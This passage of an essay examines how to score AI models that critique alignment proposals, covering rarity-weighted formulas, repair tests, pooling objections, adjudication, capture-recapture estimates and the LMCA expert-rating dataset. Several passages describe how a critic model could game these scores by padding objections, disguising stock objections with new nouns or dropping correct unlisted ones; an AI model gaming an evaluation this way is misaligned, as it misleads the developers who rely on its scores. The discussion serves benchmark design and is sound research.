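GPT-4o scored highest among the models but well below the human reviewers, and according to Lou and colleagues, most of the weaknesses that models listed were vague. These models are now about two years old, so the gap may have changed. GPT-4o did much worse inside a system that made it reflect on its reviews and combine several of them. Combining reviews may favour the points they share, which are more likely to be obvious.

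Suppose a model critiques 20 alignment proposals. A simpler version of the formula gives each objection a weight of log(20 / n), where n is the number of proposals the model raised it against.

| Objection | Proposals it was raised against | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The judge might be fooled | 16 | 0.22 |
| Parts that all look sound | 2 | 2.30 |
| Words whose meaning shifts | 1 | 3.00 |

The stock objection rightly loses nearly all its weight. But the objection about parts that all look sound gets less weight than the one about shifting words, although it describes a more serious problem. The weights also depend on which proposals the benchmark includes. If its makers added ten variants of debate and the model correctly raised the objection about sound-looking parts against all of them, n would rise to 12 out of 30 and the weight would drop to 0.92, even though the objection and the flaw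 in the original proposal would be unchanged.

The full formula gives a critique with a single objection a score of zero, however original the objection is, because m and O are both 1 and the first logarithm is therefore zero. If a critique makes several objections that have nothing in common, the first factor becomes log(m), which is 1.6 for five objections and 3.0 for twenty, so the formula adds to the incentive to list more objections.

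A critic can also score well with unusual but false objections, because the formula doesn't measure whether an objection is true. *TreeReview* (2025), which describes another AI reviewing system, reports a score of 4.62 for that system and 5.37 for a rival, though the rival's comments agreed less with those of human reviewers. Embeddings respond to topic as well as argument, so a model can make a stock objection look rarer by changing the nouns, for example from "the debaters may mislead the judge" to "the assistants may mislead the overseer".

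A developer could still use the counts to find the ten objections that a model repeats most often across proposals. An expert could then quickly sort them into empty remarks and real weaknesses that the proposals share.

### The repair test

In the repair test, someone edits the proposal to remove one weakness, the model critiques the new version, and the scorer checks whether the objection is gone. If the model raised the objection because of that weakness, it should stop raising it. Because the test doesn't compare the proposal with others, it doesn't penalize a model for finding a weakness that many proposals share.

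For example, an editor could stop debaters from avoiding precise answers by adding the 2020 rule on explicit claims to the 2018 version of debate. A model then writes ten critiques of the original, ten of a reworded version with the same rules, and ten of the repaired version. The results might look like this:

| Objection | Original | Reworded | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters can avoid precise answers | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
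| The judge might be fooled | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The objection about evasive debaters clearly depended on the missing rule. The objection about the judge didn't, but it could still depend on another flaw that the editor left in place. It starts to seem empty only if critics still raise it after every flaw has been repaired.

The reworded version is there because models don't write the same critique twice. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, ran the test in reverse by adding flaws to 133 published papers on AI and language processing. A model made edits such as turning a correlation into a causal claim, removing the condition under which a finding held, or weakening results that the conclusions depended on. Other versions had only neutral changes, such as British spelling or a few typing errors. The AI reviews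 of these neutral versions still shared only about 27% to 57% of their points with the reviews of the originals, so an objection can disappear after a repair for reasons unrelated to the repair.

Dycke and Gurevych tested 12 reviewing systems, and none responded significantly more to the flaws than to the neutral edits. The researchers compared the overall score, the share of positive comments and the number of comments related to soundness. A simulated reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered its score did differ significantly on all three measures, so the method could detect a clear reaction. But the measures are averages over whole reviews, and a system that caught an occasional flaw might not have changed them enough to show up. The systems also used older or smaller models, such as GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1.

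More recent results are better. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, inserted 1,164 contradictions into versions of 257 papers and asked a judge model whether each review identified the inserted contradiction. Their own system, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, caught more than 70% of the contradictions in a paper's main claims when it could write four reviews of each version, about four times as many as the next best system. They also gave the judge reviews of unmodified papers, where the right answer was always no, and it was correct 99.9% of the time. So at least some AI reviewers respond to what a paper says. But a contradiction is easier to find than a bad assumption, because both halves of it are in the text.

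The harder problem for alignment proposals is finding a repair that experts accept. Nobody can edit human fallibility out of debate, because a critic would be right to object to an added line such as "assume the judge never makes mistakes". Prover-estimator debate deals with obfuscated arguments, but it replaces so much of the original game that a critique of it could differ from a critique of the original for many reasons. The ELK report has no repair for the strategy that the careful robber defeats. The test therefore works best for weaknesses that somebody has already fixed, which are often not the ones developers most need a critic to find.

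Experts may disagree even about small edits. Three researchers checked a sample of the flaws that Dycke and Gurevych had inserted and judged that 90% of the flaws damaged the paper's soundness. But where more than one researcher rated the same edit, their agreement on this question was only 0.20, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The scorer can run the test without asking for new critiques by showing an expert the repaired proposal and the original objection, and asking whether the objection still applies. This removes the random differences between critiques, though it still needs an accepted repair.

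### Asking for the step and a case

All three tests look for generic objections after the critic has written them. It is simpler to instruct the critic to name, for every objection, the step of the proposal that fails and a concrete case in which it fails. The hospital example would meet this standard for debate. The step that fails is the limit on how long the debaters may argue, and the case is a judge who has to guess whether the program converts the units.

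Some weaknesses are assumptions or omissions that don't belong to any one step, but a critic can still name the step that depends on them. For example, if a version of debate combines evidence by voting but never checks that the evidence is independent, the vote is the step that fails.

A model can also follow these instructions without having a real objection. "The judge picks the winner, and in a debate about vaccines he might pick the wrong side" includes a step and a case, but gives no reason he would be wrong. The scorer can ask whether the case depends on anything in the proposal. Here it doesn't, because anyone deciding about vaccines might get it wrong. In the hospital example, the judge has to guess only because the debate ends too early.

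A generic objection can also look specific because it includes details from the text. *MARG* (D'Arcy, Hope and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of such an AI review comment. The comment names six methods that a paper had compared with its own, but its request for comparisons with "other state-of-the-art methods" could apply to almost any machine-learning paper.

*MARG* contains an early measurement of how often AI reviewers write generic comments. Its system divides a paper among several copies of GPT-4 and adds others that concentrate on experiments, clarity or impact. Nine researchers uploaded papers and rated whether each comment was specific to the paper or could apply to many. They were told that a long comment isn't necessarily a specific one. They rated 71% of the system's comments as specific, compared with 40% for the system that Liang and colleagues had built. Readers therefore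 found most of the Liang system's comments generic, even though its overlap almost vanished when the reviews were shuffled. With so few participants, the difference between the two systems could be due to chance (p = 0.08), although the difference in comments rated "very specific" was clearer (p = 0.002).

Participants also found specific comments more useful, as long as they were right. Of the comments they considered accurate, they rated 57% of the specific ones as good, but only 19% of the generic ones. They rated 97% of the comments with a major inaccuracy as bad. Six of the nine participants also found the new system's reviews far too long.

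D'Arcy and colleagues also required a generated comment to be at least as specific as the human comment to count as a match. Without this requirement, the system built by Liang and colleagues appeared to recover far more of the human reviewers' points, because many of its comments were vaguer versions of them. A judge who insists on the mechanism already excludes most such matches, but comparing specificity is worth adding when some entries on the list are loosely written.

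Newer systems seem to have improved. In 38 sessions, researchers tried Teo and colleagues' system on their own manuscripts and rated every section of its reviews as clearly more specific than neutral. The system also made fewer general comments than human reviewers. However, a comment counted as general only if it was about the paper as a whole, so a request for more experiments would count as specific. *EGTR-Review* (2026) uses a judge model to grade how well a review focuses on the particular paper, from 1 to 10, with high marks for discussing concrete aspects such as the method or the results. A review could discuss these and still make only requests that would suit any paper in the field.

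When the researchers in those sessions marked individual comments as right or wrong, they agreed with only 68% of the weaknesses, the lowest share for any part of the review. Some of the weaknesses they rejected may have been real, since authors aren't neutral judges of their own work. But an objection can name a step and describe a case and still be wrong, so somebody has to check whether the case could happen.

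## Valid objections missing from the list, and listed ones that are wrong

An objection that matches no entry on the reference list may be a mistake or the best point in the critique, and nobody can tell which from the list alone. With the August 2026 list for debate, for example, the objection about unwanted disclosure would have scored the same as the mistaken objection that debate fails because it needs three agents.

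An objection missing from the list may already have been published. Someone may have made the same point in a forum reply that the compiler never read, or the compiler may have read it and left it out as minor. Only a search can show that nobody has published it. Whether the model came up with the objection itself is a separate question. If a model worked out the obfuscated arguments problem from the 2018 debate paper, with no later work in its training data, it would have discovered the problem independently, even though the field has known about it since 2020. Another model might raise a point that no other critic raises, but only because it remembers an obscure comment.

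To credit an objection fairly, a scorer only has to check whether the proposal has the flaw it describes. A literature search is necessary only if a developer wants to claim that a model found something the field had missed.

### Four policies

Suppose the list of weaknesses for debate has five equally weighted entries, and a critique raises six objections. Two match entries on the list, two are valid but unlisted, and two are wrong. The table shows how this critique scores under four policies for unlisted objections.

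| Policy | Precision | Recall | What a critic learns to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 2/6 = 33% | 2/5 = 40% | Repeat known weaknesses |
| Ignore them | 2/2 = 100% | 2/5 = 40% | Guess freely |
| Adjudicate them | 4/6 = 67% | 2/5 = 40% | Make valid objections, preferably listed ones |
| Adjudicate them and add the valid ones | 4/6 = 67% | 4/7 = 57% | Look for weaknesses that nobody has listed |

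Counting unlisted objections as wrong takes the least work, but training on this score will teach a critic to leave out objections that are very likely to be correct if experts are unlikely to have listed them. Ignoring unlisted objections removes that pressure, but it also removes the penalty for false ones, so the critique in the example gets perfect precision despite its two errors. Limiting the number of objections reduces this harm, because each bad guess then takes the place of a better one.

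Adjudication separates valid objections from errors, but matching a listed weakness still raises a critique's score more than making a valid unlisted objection. Under the third policy, the example critique has an F1 of 50%. If one of its valid unlisted objections had matched a listed weakness instead, precision would be the same, but recall would rise to 60% and F1 to 63%.

Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) used this policy in *PaperCritic* to train a small model to review machine-learning papers, with F1 as the reward. A point counted towards precision, whether or not it was on the list, if its premises were correct and it raised at least a moderate concern about one of the paper's main claims. The second condition guards against padding with true but trivial points. Of the 23,215 points collected for training and testing, 28% were sound but not substantive. The trained model beat the frontier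 models they compared it with on papers from the same conference. GPT-5.4 both labelled the training points and graded the test, so the model may partly have learned what GPT-5.4 rates highly, but Ryu and colleagues report that the method also worked with a different grader.

Adding valid objections to the list gives critiques full credit for finding them. But it also changes the test, so a critique that recovered two of five weaknesses last month now recovers two of seven. Evaluators have to recalculate all the scores before comparing them.

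### How often unlisted objections are right

The choice of policy matters little if nearly all unlisted objections are wrong. The best evidence on this comes from a May 2026 study by Kim and colleagues, in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The papers were in the physical, biological and health sciences. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI reviewers. Each AI reviewer could read the manuscript, supplementary files and any submitted code, search the web, and raise up to five points per paper.

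The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of the correct ones and, for those that were at least marginally significant, judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well evidenced |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
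| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human, but a larger share of their correct points were important. On the combined measure, only GPT-5.2 was clearly ahead of the best human. Kim and colleagues regard the limit of five points as a handicap for the AI reviewers. The limit may also have helped the AI reviewers, because human reviewers could add as many minor remarks as they liked.

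After correction for the judge's matching errors, about 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms (95% confidence interval 16% to 35%) matched nothing the paper's human reviewers had said. The scientists rated 82% of these unmatched criticisms correct, about the same as the 84% for matched ones. The unmatched criticisms were somewhat less important, since 58% of the correct ones received the highest rating for significance, compared with 64% of the correct matched ones. For every 100 AI criticisms, a scorer who counted all the unmatched ones as errors would therefore reject about 21 correct criticisms along with 5 wrong ones.

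*DIAGPaper* reports a similar result from a much smaller check. Three senior PhD students judged 50 criticisms that did not closely match anything the human reviewers had written. By majority vote, they found between 63% and 89% of the criticisms valid, depending on which of five systems had produced them. With around ten criticisms per system, the differences between systems mean little.

These rates may not apply to alignment proposals. Each *Nature* paper had about 25 human criticisms to match against, so a list of five or six weaknesses in a proposal would leave many more valid objections unmatched. But objections to a proposal that nobody can test may be wrong more often or impossible to settle.

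The scientists also left 260 comments on the weaknesses of the AI reviewers. Their most common complaint, in 54 comments, was that the reviewers didn't know the field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for leaving out details that outsiders would need to repeat the analysis. The expert replied that CERN keeps this material internal and that nobody expects authors to publish it. In another 46 comments, the scientists called the reviewers' demands too harsh or beyond the paper's scope. In 37 cases, the AI reviewer said that something was missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 faulted an air-pollution study for not correcting a known bias in climate models, but the paper gives an equation for that correction and explains it over several lines. The scientists also complained that the three AI reviewers repeated each other (28 comments) or that their reviews were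 vague or wordy (24).

A critic of alignment proposals can make similar mistakes. The critic might object that the ELK report contains no experiments, ignoring the report's deliberate use of a worst-case method. The critic might also claim that the paper on prover-estimator debate never considers unstable arguments, although its introduction discusses them.

### Pooling objections from many critics

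Researchers who evaluate search engines have long faced the problem of good answers missing from the answer key. Nobody can read half a million documents to find all those relevant to a query, so TREC, a search evaluation series, used *pooling*. Many search systems run the same query, the organisers collect the top results from each, and an assessor judges every document in the pool. Documents outside the pool count as not relevant.

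A scorer could do the same for critiques by pooling objections to one proposal from several experts and models, merging the duplicates, having every objection adjudicated, and putting the valid ones on the list. The scorer would then rescore all the critics against that list. The experts' original list would be one contribution to the pool, and a model that contributed would get credit for valid objections the experts missed.

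However, pooling can be unfair to critics that join later. Suppose two experts and three models produce a pool of ten valid weaknesses. A fourth model arrives a month later and raises five objections, of which three match the pool, one is valid but new, and one is wrong. If unmatched objections count as wrong, the fourth model has a precision of 60% and a recall of 30%. If its valid objections had been included in the pool, its precision would have been 80% and its recall 4/11, or 36%.

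*Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for search systems. The researchers compared 11 systems on four document collections. They then treated each of six families of systems in turn as a newcomer, by removing the judgements of documents that only that family had found and counting those documents as irrelevant. Across the four collections, 19 pairs of systems switched places in the rankings. Ten of the switches were on one collection and none were on another, where different families had found more of the same documents. Judging each newcomer's additional documents removed all 19 errors, but this is largely true by construction, since it restores the judgements that the researchers had removed.

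A large and varied pool can fairly evaluate systems that did not contribute to it, even without new judgements. In 1999, TREC built its eighth collection from 71 sets of search results, and assessors judged 86,830 documents for 50 queries. In *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) added results from modern systems and from older ones that had not contributed to the pool. Assessors judged 3,842 new documents and found only 158 relevant. The new judgements hardly changed the ranking of 134 sets of results.

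A few models critiquing the same proposal form a much narrower pool. Kim and colleagues paired every criticism by one reviewer with every criticism by another reviewer of the same paper. The two criticisms matched in 21% of pairs when both reviewers were AI systems, compared with about 3% when both were human. A fourth or fifth model may therefore add few new weaknesses to the pool, and human critics are worth including even if they take longer. In the 1999 collection, most of the relevant documents that only one participant found came from searches in which people had intervened.

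Voorhees and colleagues describe a test for whether a pool is broad enough, which would also work for critiques. For each critic, the scorer removes from the list the valid weaknesses that only that critic found, then scores the critic again as if it were an outsider. If scores fall sharply, the list isn't yet fair to newcomers, but it could still be unfair to them even if scores hold up, because the test can only use critics already in the pool. It also helps to report how many of each critic's objections nobody has judged. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) describes the equivalent check for search systems and warns that if two systems have different shares of unjudged documents, the missing judgements may explain the difference in their scores.

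The safest rule is to judge every unmatched objection from each new critic and add the valid ones to the list. Under this rule, existing critics' objections have all been judged already, so updating their scores takes only arithmetic. Each added weakness lowers their recall on that proposal without changing their ranking on it, but their ranking by average recall across proposals can change. Suppose critic A finds four of the five listed weaknesses in debate and one of five in amplification, while critic B finds one and three. A leads by an average of 50% to 40%. If new critics add five more weaknesses to the debate list, A's average drops to 30% and B's to 35%. Every published score should therefore include the date of the list version used.

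### How to adjudicate an objection

An adjudicator who recognises a model's style may be too harsh or too generous, so someone else should prepare the objections. That person merges duplicates, rewrites each objection in the same plain style, and mixes the human ones with the AI ones. The mix should include a few established weaknesses and a few objections that are clearly wrong. If the adjudicators reject the established weaknesses or accept the wrong objections, their other verdicts are unreliable too.

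Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers*, took similar care with ReviewCritique, a dataset of human and AI reviews in which experts marked the faulty sentences. A separate group annotated the AI reviews without being told where they came from, although the researchers admit that some may have guessed. The scientists in the *Nature* study could probably tell which criticisms were AI-written, because those all had a claim followed by quotations and comments.

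Two experts then judge each objection separately. They write down what the objection assumes about the proposal, whether that assumption is true of the version under review, and whether the failure would follow. One expert is not enough because experts often disagree about which objections are wrong. When Kim and colleagues had two scientists rate the same 908 criticisms, the scientists agreed on correctness 86% of the time. But the scientists rated most criticisms correct, so they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance alone. These figures imply that when one scientist rejected a criticism, the other also rejected it only about a third of the time.

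Next, someone who knows the proposal well, ideally one of its authors, writes the best reply to each objection. A reply may point to a rule the critic missed or show that the supposed failure can't happen. The experts read the replies and may change their verdicts, but the defender doesn't get a vote. Du and colleagues had their annotators read authors' replies to reviews but didn't let the replies decide what counted as faulty. Authors can overstate their work, sometimes accept a bad criticism to satisfy the reviewer, and leave some points unanswered.

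*DIAGPaper* automates this exchange. One AI agent, the reviewer, proposes a weakness, and another plays the paper's author. The author agent labels the weakness fully valid, partially valid or invalid, and rates how strongly the text supports it. The two can argue for up to three rounds, and the system drops weaknesses that score too low. In one case, the reviewer agent criticized a paper on antibodies for not trying other training objectives. The author agent replied that the paper justified its choice and tested it, and the system dropped the weakness. The system kept 14 of the 36 weaknesses proposed for that paper, and about 40% on average. Without the author agent, the system's F1 against valid human criticisms fell from 50% to 45%.

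An automatic defender of this kind could wrongly reject good objections to alignment proposals. *DIAGPaper* treats a weakness as valid if specific passages in the paper support it, but some of the best objections concern unstated assumptions. For example, no passage in the 2018 debate paper mentions obfuscated arguments. The defender should therefore have to answer the objection itself, and the lack of a supporting quotation shouldn't count against it.

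If the two experts still disagree, a third can decide, as a senior researcher did for ReviewCritique. But the third expert should also be able to answer "unresolved". Suppose a critic objects that ordinary training won't find a good strategy for Bob in prover-estimator debate. Only an experiment could settle this, so nobody yet knows whether the objection is valid. Ryu and colleagues include an "uncertain" grade but count it as not sound when they calculate precision. This is reasonable if a developer wants reviews that are safe to act on, but in alignment it would penalize critics for raising the questions that researchers most need to investigate.

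Scorers can leave unresolved objections out of the main precision score if they report how much those objections could change it. For example, a critique with four valid objections, two invalid ones and two unresolved ones has a precision of 4/6, or 67%. Counting the unresolved ones would lower it to 50% if both were invalid and raise it to 75% if both were valid. Scorers should mark an objection as unresolved only if it is clear enough to be true or false, because otherwise a critic could avoid being marked wrong by writing obscurely.

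Adjudication perhaps takes less time than expected. The scientists in the *Nature* study spent an average of about seven minutes on each judgement. At that rate, two experts could both judge 40 objections in about ten hours combined. Objections to a conceptual proposal will probably take longer, especially if the experts also have to read a defender's replies. A model could do a first pass, and the one that Ryu and colleagues used agreed with experts on machine-learning papers about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Conceptual arguments may be harder for models to judge, since Cooper and colleagues found that letting models think before they answer doesn't help them much in judging critiques.

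### Estimating how much is still missing

Even a large pool of objections contains only the ones somebody noticed. Biologists have a similar problem when they can't catch every animal they want to count. They catch some, mark and release them, then catch another group and see how many already have marks. If many do, the population is probably small. Software engineers have used this method, called *capture-recapture*, since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain in a program after an inspection, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

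Suppose one expert finds six weaknesses in a proposal and another finds five, with three in common. Together they know of eight. The second expert found three of the first expert's six, or half. If she finds half of all weaknesses, her five must be half of the total, so there are about ten:

estimated total = (6 × 5) / 3 = 10

*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) derives the formula by sorting faults into four groups. Here, three weaknesses were found by both experts, three by only the first, two by only the second, and an unknown number x by neither. If the experts' findings are independent, the odds that the second finds a weakness are the same whether or not the first did, so 3/3 = 2/x and x is 2. The eight known weaknesses would then be 80% of the total.

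With such small numbers, one matching decision can change the result a great deal. If the judge misses that two differently worded entries describe the same weakness, the experts appear to share only two weaknesses, the estimate rises to 15, and the number of known weaknesses rises to nine. Surveys of people have the same problem, and *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities* lists unrecognised duplicates as one reason its figures may be too high. Chapman's correction for small samples adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one at the end. It gives 9.5 in the original example and 13 with the missed match. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated inspections by two people and found that this version worked best for deciding whether to inspect a program again.

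The larger problem is that the experts' lists may not be independent. If one expert is more likely to list a weakness when the other does, the overlap is too large and the estimated total too low. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes this problem in disease records, where the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis often also report the case to other registers. Experts on debate who have read the same posts are dependent in a similar way, and may all miss weaknesses those posts left out.

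The same thing can happen without any contact between the experts if some weaknesses are easier to see than others. Suppose a proposal has 8 obvious weaknesses, which each expert finds 75% of the time, and 12 subtle ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average, each expert finds 7.2 weaknesses, and they share about 4.6. The formula gives a total of about 11, but the true total is 20.

Models are worse sources for this estimate than people, because two models that agree on nearly everything can make an incomplete list look complete. The formula is equivalent to dividing one by the share of pairs that match. In the example, 3 of 30 possible pairs match, or 10%, which gives ten weaknesses. Applied roughly to the overlap rates in the *Nature* study, it implies about 30 issues per paper if the two reviewers are human, but only about 5 for the same papers if both are AI systems. Part of the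 gap may come from the limit of five points, which encouraged every AI reviewer to pick the most obvious problems.

With a third source, researchers can estimate some of the dependence between the others. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* used three rounds of contact with the same population and compared statistical models that allowed for dependence between different pairs of rounds. For a single proposal, three experts who each find five or six weaknesses would provide too little data to estimate dependence this way. The scorer can still use the simple estimate as a warning that the reference list is incomplete. If two experts' lists imply ten weaknesses and the reference list has eight, at least a few are probably missing, and unlisted objections are worth adjudicating. If the estimate is also eight, that is weak evidence that nothing is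 missing. The estimate shouldn't replace the length of the reference list when calculating recall, because nobody can check whether a critique found a weakness that hasn't been identified.

A false entry also distorts the estimate. If one of the first expert's unshared weaknesses isn't real, her count drops to five and the estimate to about 8.3.

### When the list is wrong

Experts sometimes list weaknesses that aren't real. For ReviewCritique, Du and colleagues collected 380 human reviews of 100 language-processing papers from two leading conferences. A team of 40 researchers with reviewing experience marked the sentences that were factually wrong, unsupported, unhelpful or merely emotional. They faulted 6% of the sentences, but 72% of the reviews contained at least one such sentence. The share is much higher among criticisms alone, since reviews also contain summary and praise. *DIAGPaper*,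 which tested its system on this dataset, counts 1,374 valid and 364 invalid statements of weakness, so about 21% were invalid.

Not all of the faulty criticisms were false, because a true criticism without evidence also counted as faulty. The most common faults were misunderstanding the paper (23%), overlooking something it said (20%) and making a claim without enough expertise (18%). The AI reviews came from models of 2024, including GPT-4, and 14% of the sentences in these reviews were faulty. Their most common fault was asking for work outside the paper's scope, which newer AI reviewers also did in the *Nature* study. Ryu and colleagues assembled a larger collection of points from human reviewers and GPT-5.2, and 45% of those points failed the test for soundness, counting uncertain ones as failures.

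If wrong objections stay on the list, critics lose recall for correctly leaving them out. Suppose one of five entries is wrong. A critic that finds only the four real weaknesses gets a recall of 80%, while one that also repeats the experts' mistake gets 100%. For example, someone compiling the list for the 2020 version of debate might copy in the outdated objection about evasive debaters. A critic that read the new rules and dropped the objection would then score lower than if it had included it.

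Listed objections should therefore go through the same adjudication as unlisted ones, preferably shuffled together with them, so that experts don't give the listed ones the benefit of the doubt. Kim and colleagues did something similar for their automatic benchmark, PeerReview Bench. Recall counts only human criticisms that the scientists rated correct, significant and well evidenced. For precision, a model judges every AI criticism by the same three standards, whether or not a human also made it. On this benchmark, GPT-5.4 had 94% precision but only 27% recall, while Claude Opus 4.5 had 75% and 38%. A score based on recall alone would not show that nearly all of GPT-5.4's criticisms were judged to meet those standards.

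Entries that experts still dispute should count toward a separate recall score, not the main one. For example, Yudkowsky raised doubts about amplification, and Christiano accepted the difficulty but not its severity. Deleting such entries would leave only weaknesses that everyone accepts, and critics that find those may mostly be repeating common opinion.

The rejected entries are worth keeping too, because they can show whether a critic copies experts' mistakes. *DIAGPaper* compared AI reviews with both the valid and the invalid human criticisms. GPT-4o had an F1 of 46% against the valid ones and 41% against the invalid ones, so either its reviews overlapped with mistakes almost as much as with real weaknesses, or the similarity measure mostly detected shared topics. A low overlap with the invalid criticisms doesn't show that a critic is good, since a model that writes nonsense will match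 neither set. *DIAGPaper* therefore divided the overlap with invalid criticisms by the product of precision and recall on the valid ones, so that a model can't get a good result just by matching nothing.

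## How far expert and model judges can be trusted

When a critique raises an objection that isn't on the experts' list, an expert or a model has to decide whether it is valid. The most direct evidence on how well either can do this comes from LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), Cooper and colleagues' dataset of expert-rated arguments. Each item pairs a *position*, anything from a single claim to a long essay, with a critique of it, and at least one person rates how good the critique is.

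Cooper and colleagues defend the premise that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. They point out that philosophers have settled few of their large debates, yet both sides often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach the arguments. Their own rating sessions gave this some support. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was correct still ended up largely agreeing on how strong the critique was.

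The dataset has two versions. The paper, dated September 2025, describes 951 critiques of 442 positions, with 1,458 ratings. Models wrote about half of the critiques. By August 2026, Cooper and colleagues had 1,461 arguments against 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. The detailed figures on how far experts agree come from the 2025 version, and the latest model scores from the 2026 version.

### Seven ratings

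Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1. A higher score is better on every measure except dead weight, and a low "single issue" score only means that the critique covers several problems.

| Rating | What the rater asks |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
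| Correctness | What share of the critique is true? |
| Clarity | Can a careful reader pin down what it means? |
| Dead weight | How much of it neither argues, clarifies nor gives relevant information? |
| Single issue | Does it stick to one problem? |
| Overall | How good is it, all things considered? |

Centrality multiplied by strength measures how much a critique should reduce the confidence of a reader who found the position convincing. If a critique attacks claims that support half of the case (centrality 0.5) and refutes half of their content (strength 0.5), the product is 0.25, and a reader who was certain of the position should now be 75% confident.

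Cooper and colleagues use the product because two raters can reach the same verdict for different reasons. Suppose a critic correctly says that approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they approve of, fails a certain criterion, but wrongly calls that criterion vital. One rater may say that the critic attacked something central and didn't succeed, while another may say that the critic succeeded against something trivial. Their separate ratings for centrality and success are far apart, but both products are low.

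The rater starts with the product and adjusts it for insight, clarity and errors to get the overall rating. A perfect refutation in a muddled, error-filled critique might get 0.5 instead of 1. Bad arguments lower the correctness rating but don't usually reduce the product, so a critique with one sound argument and nine wrong ones gets the same product as the sound argument alone. Dead weight covers remarks such as the complaint that a position ignores "nuanced complexities", when the critic never says which ones. It doesn't cover bad arguments or wordiness.

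People who adjudicate objections to alignment proposals could adopt most of this rubric, but they would have to change how it treats centrality. LMCA raters read positions fairly literally. If a text claims only that one voting system resists tactical voting better than another, the objection that the first elects more extreme candidates gets a centrality of 0, because the text doesn't claim that the system is better overall. By the same rule, the objection that debaters may disclose unwanted information would hardly count against a paper that claims only that debate produces true answers, but a developer who plans to use debate would still want to know about it. Adjudicators should therefore judge centrality by how much an objection weakens the case for using the proposal, even where the paper doesn't make that case.

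Another of the rubric's rules suits alignment well. Normally a critique loses some strength if a small, obvious change to the position would avoid it. But if the position proposes an alignment technique, a critique that points out a loophole keeps its high score even when the loophole is easy to patch.

### How closely experts agree

To measure agreement, Cooper and colleagues chose 52 critiques of 19 positions at random. Four people rated all of them, a fifth rated the first 43, and a sixth rated the first 23. Nobody could see the others' ratings. The raters then discussed their disagreements and revised their ratings, which took seven to eight hours across two meetings and some more time in writing. They were instructed to change a rating only because of something about the argument, not just because other people disagreed.

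The distance between two sets of ratings is a weighted average, where Δ is the difference between the two raters:

distance = 0.5 × |Δ overall| + 0.2 × |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 × |Δ clarity| + 0.1 × |Δ correctness| + 0.05 × |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 × |Δ single issue|

The raters' initial ratings were, on average, 0.081 to 0.127 away from the group's final average, depending on the rater, and their final ratings were 0.058 to 0.069 away. In the vast majority of cases where raters had disagreed strongly, their final ratings were all within 0.3 of each other.

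Some of this convergence is automatic, since the final average includes each rater's own final rating. People who argue for hours may also move towards each other for social reasons, whatever their instructions. To find out whether the discussion brought the raters closer to other experts' views, somebody would have to ask experts who weren't in the meetings.

Three large disagreements remained. In one, the raters read the text differently and each found the other reading implausible. Another was over a critique of the position that poverty doesn't make people less free, since only outside interference can. The critic compared a person born without legs with one whose government removes their legs at birth, and found it odd to say that only the second is unfree to walk. The published overall ratings of this critique range from 0.35 to 0.78. For the two raters furthest apart, the formula above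 gives a distance of about 0.40.

The last case was a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by moving households if necessary. The critic replied that people have a right to choose where they live. Ratings of this reply ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, and the dispute was over whether the point was already "priced in". Anyone who proposes moving people against their will presumably knows that this overrides their choice, so the reply might add nothing new.

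The same question comes up with alignment proposals. Irving, Christiano and Amodei obviously knew in 2018 that human judges make mistakes, so they had already taken that basic objection into account. It is less clear whether they had considered that judges will make more mistakes when both debaters are much smarter than the judges. Adjudicators should agree on what the authors can be assumed to know before rating anything. Cooper and colleagues expect fewer such disputes if positions include more background, and alignment papers usually contain plenty. But a long text can still be unclear about its main point. The raters disagreed about the intended conclusion of one blog post, even though its author, Oesterheld, was on the rating team.

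Small differences in the middle of the scale mean little. Between about 0.2 and 0.8, raters who were less than 0.3 apart sometimes couldn't find any concrete reason for the gap. Near the ends, even the difference between 0.01 and 0.1 usually had a concrete reason. This is another reason for adjudicators to use only a few grades, such as invalid, minor and serious.

LMCA also depends heavily on one person. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the paper and all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments in the later version. The later version has 2,140 ratings in total, so more than half of its arguments have only one. In the 52-critique test, her first ratings were 0.123 from the final average. She then rechecked most of them before seeing anyone else's, which reduced the distance to 0.077. She could see the best models' ratings while she did this, but they seemed to help much less than the rechecking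 itself. Organisers with a small budget might therefore want to have each expert rate everything twice before arranging any meetings.

Across the whole dataset, she also reviewed the cases where she disagreed most with the strongest model judges. This review probably corrected mistakes, but it means the human ratings aren't fully independent of the models researchers compare with them.

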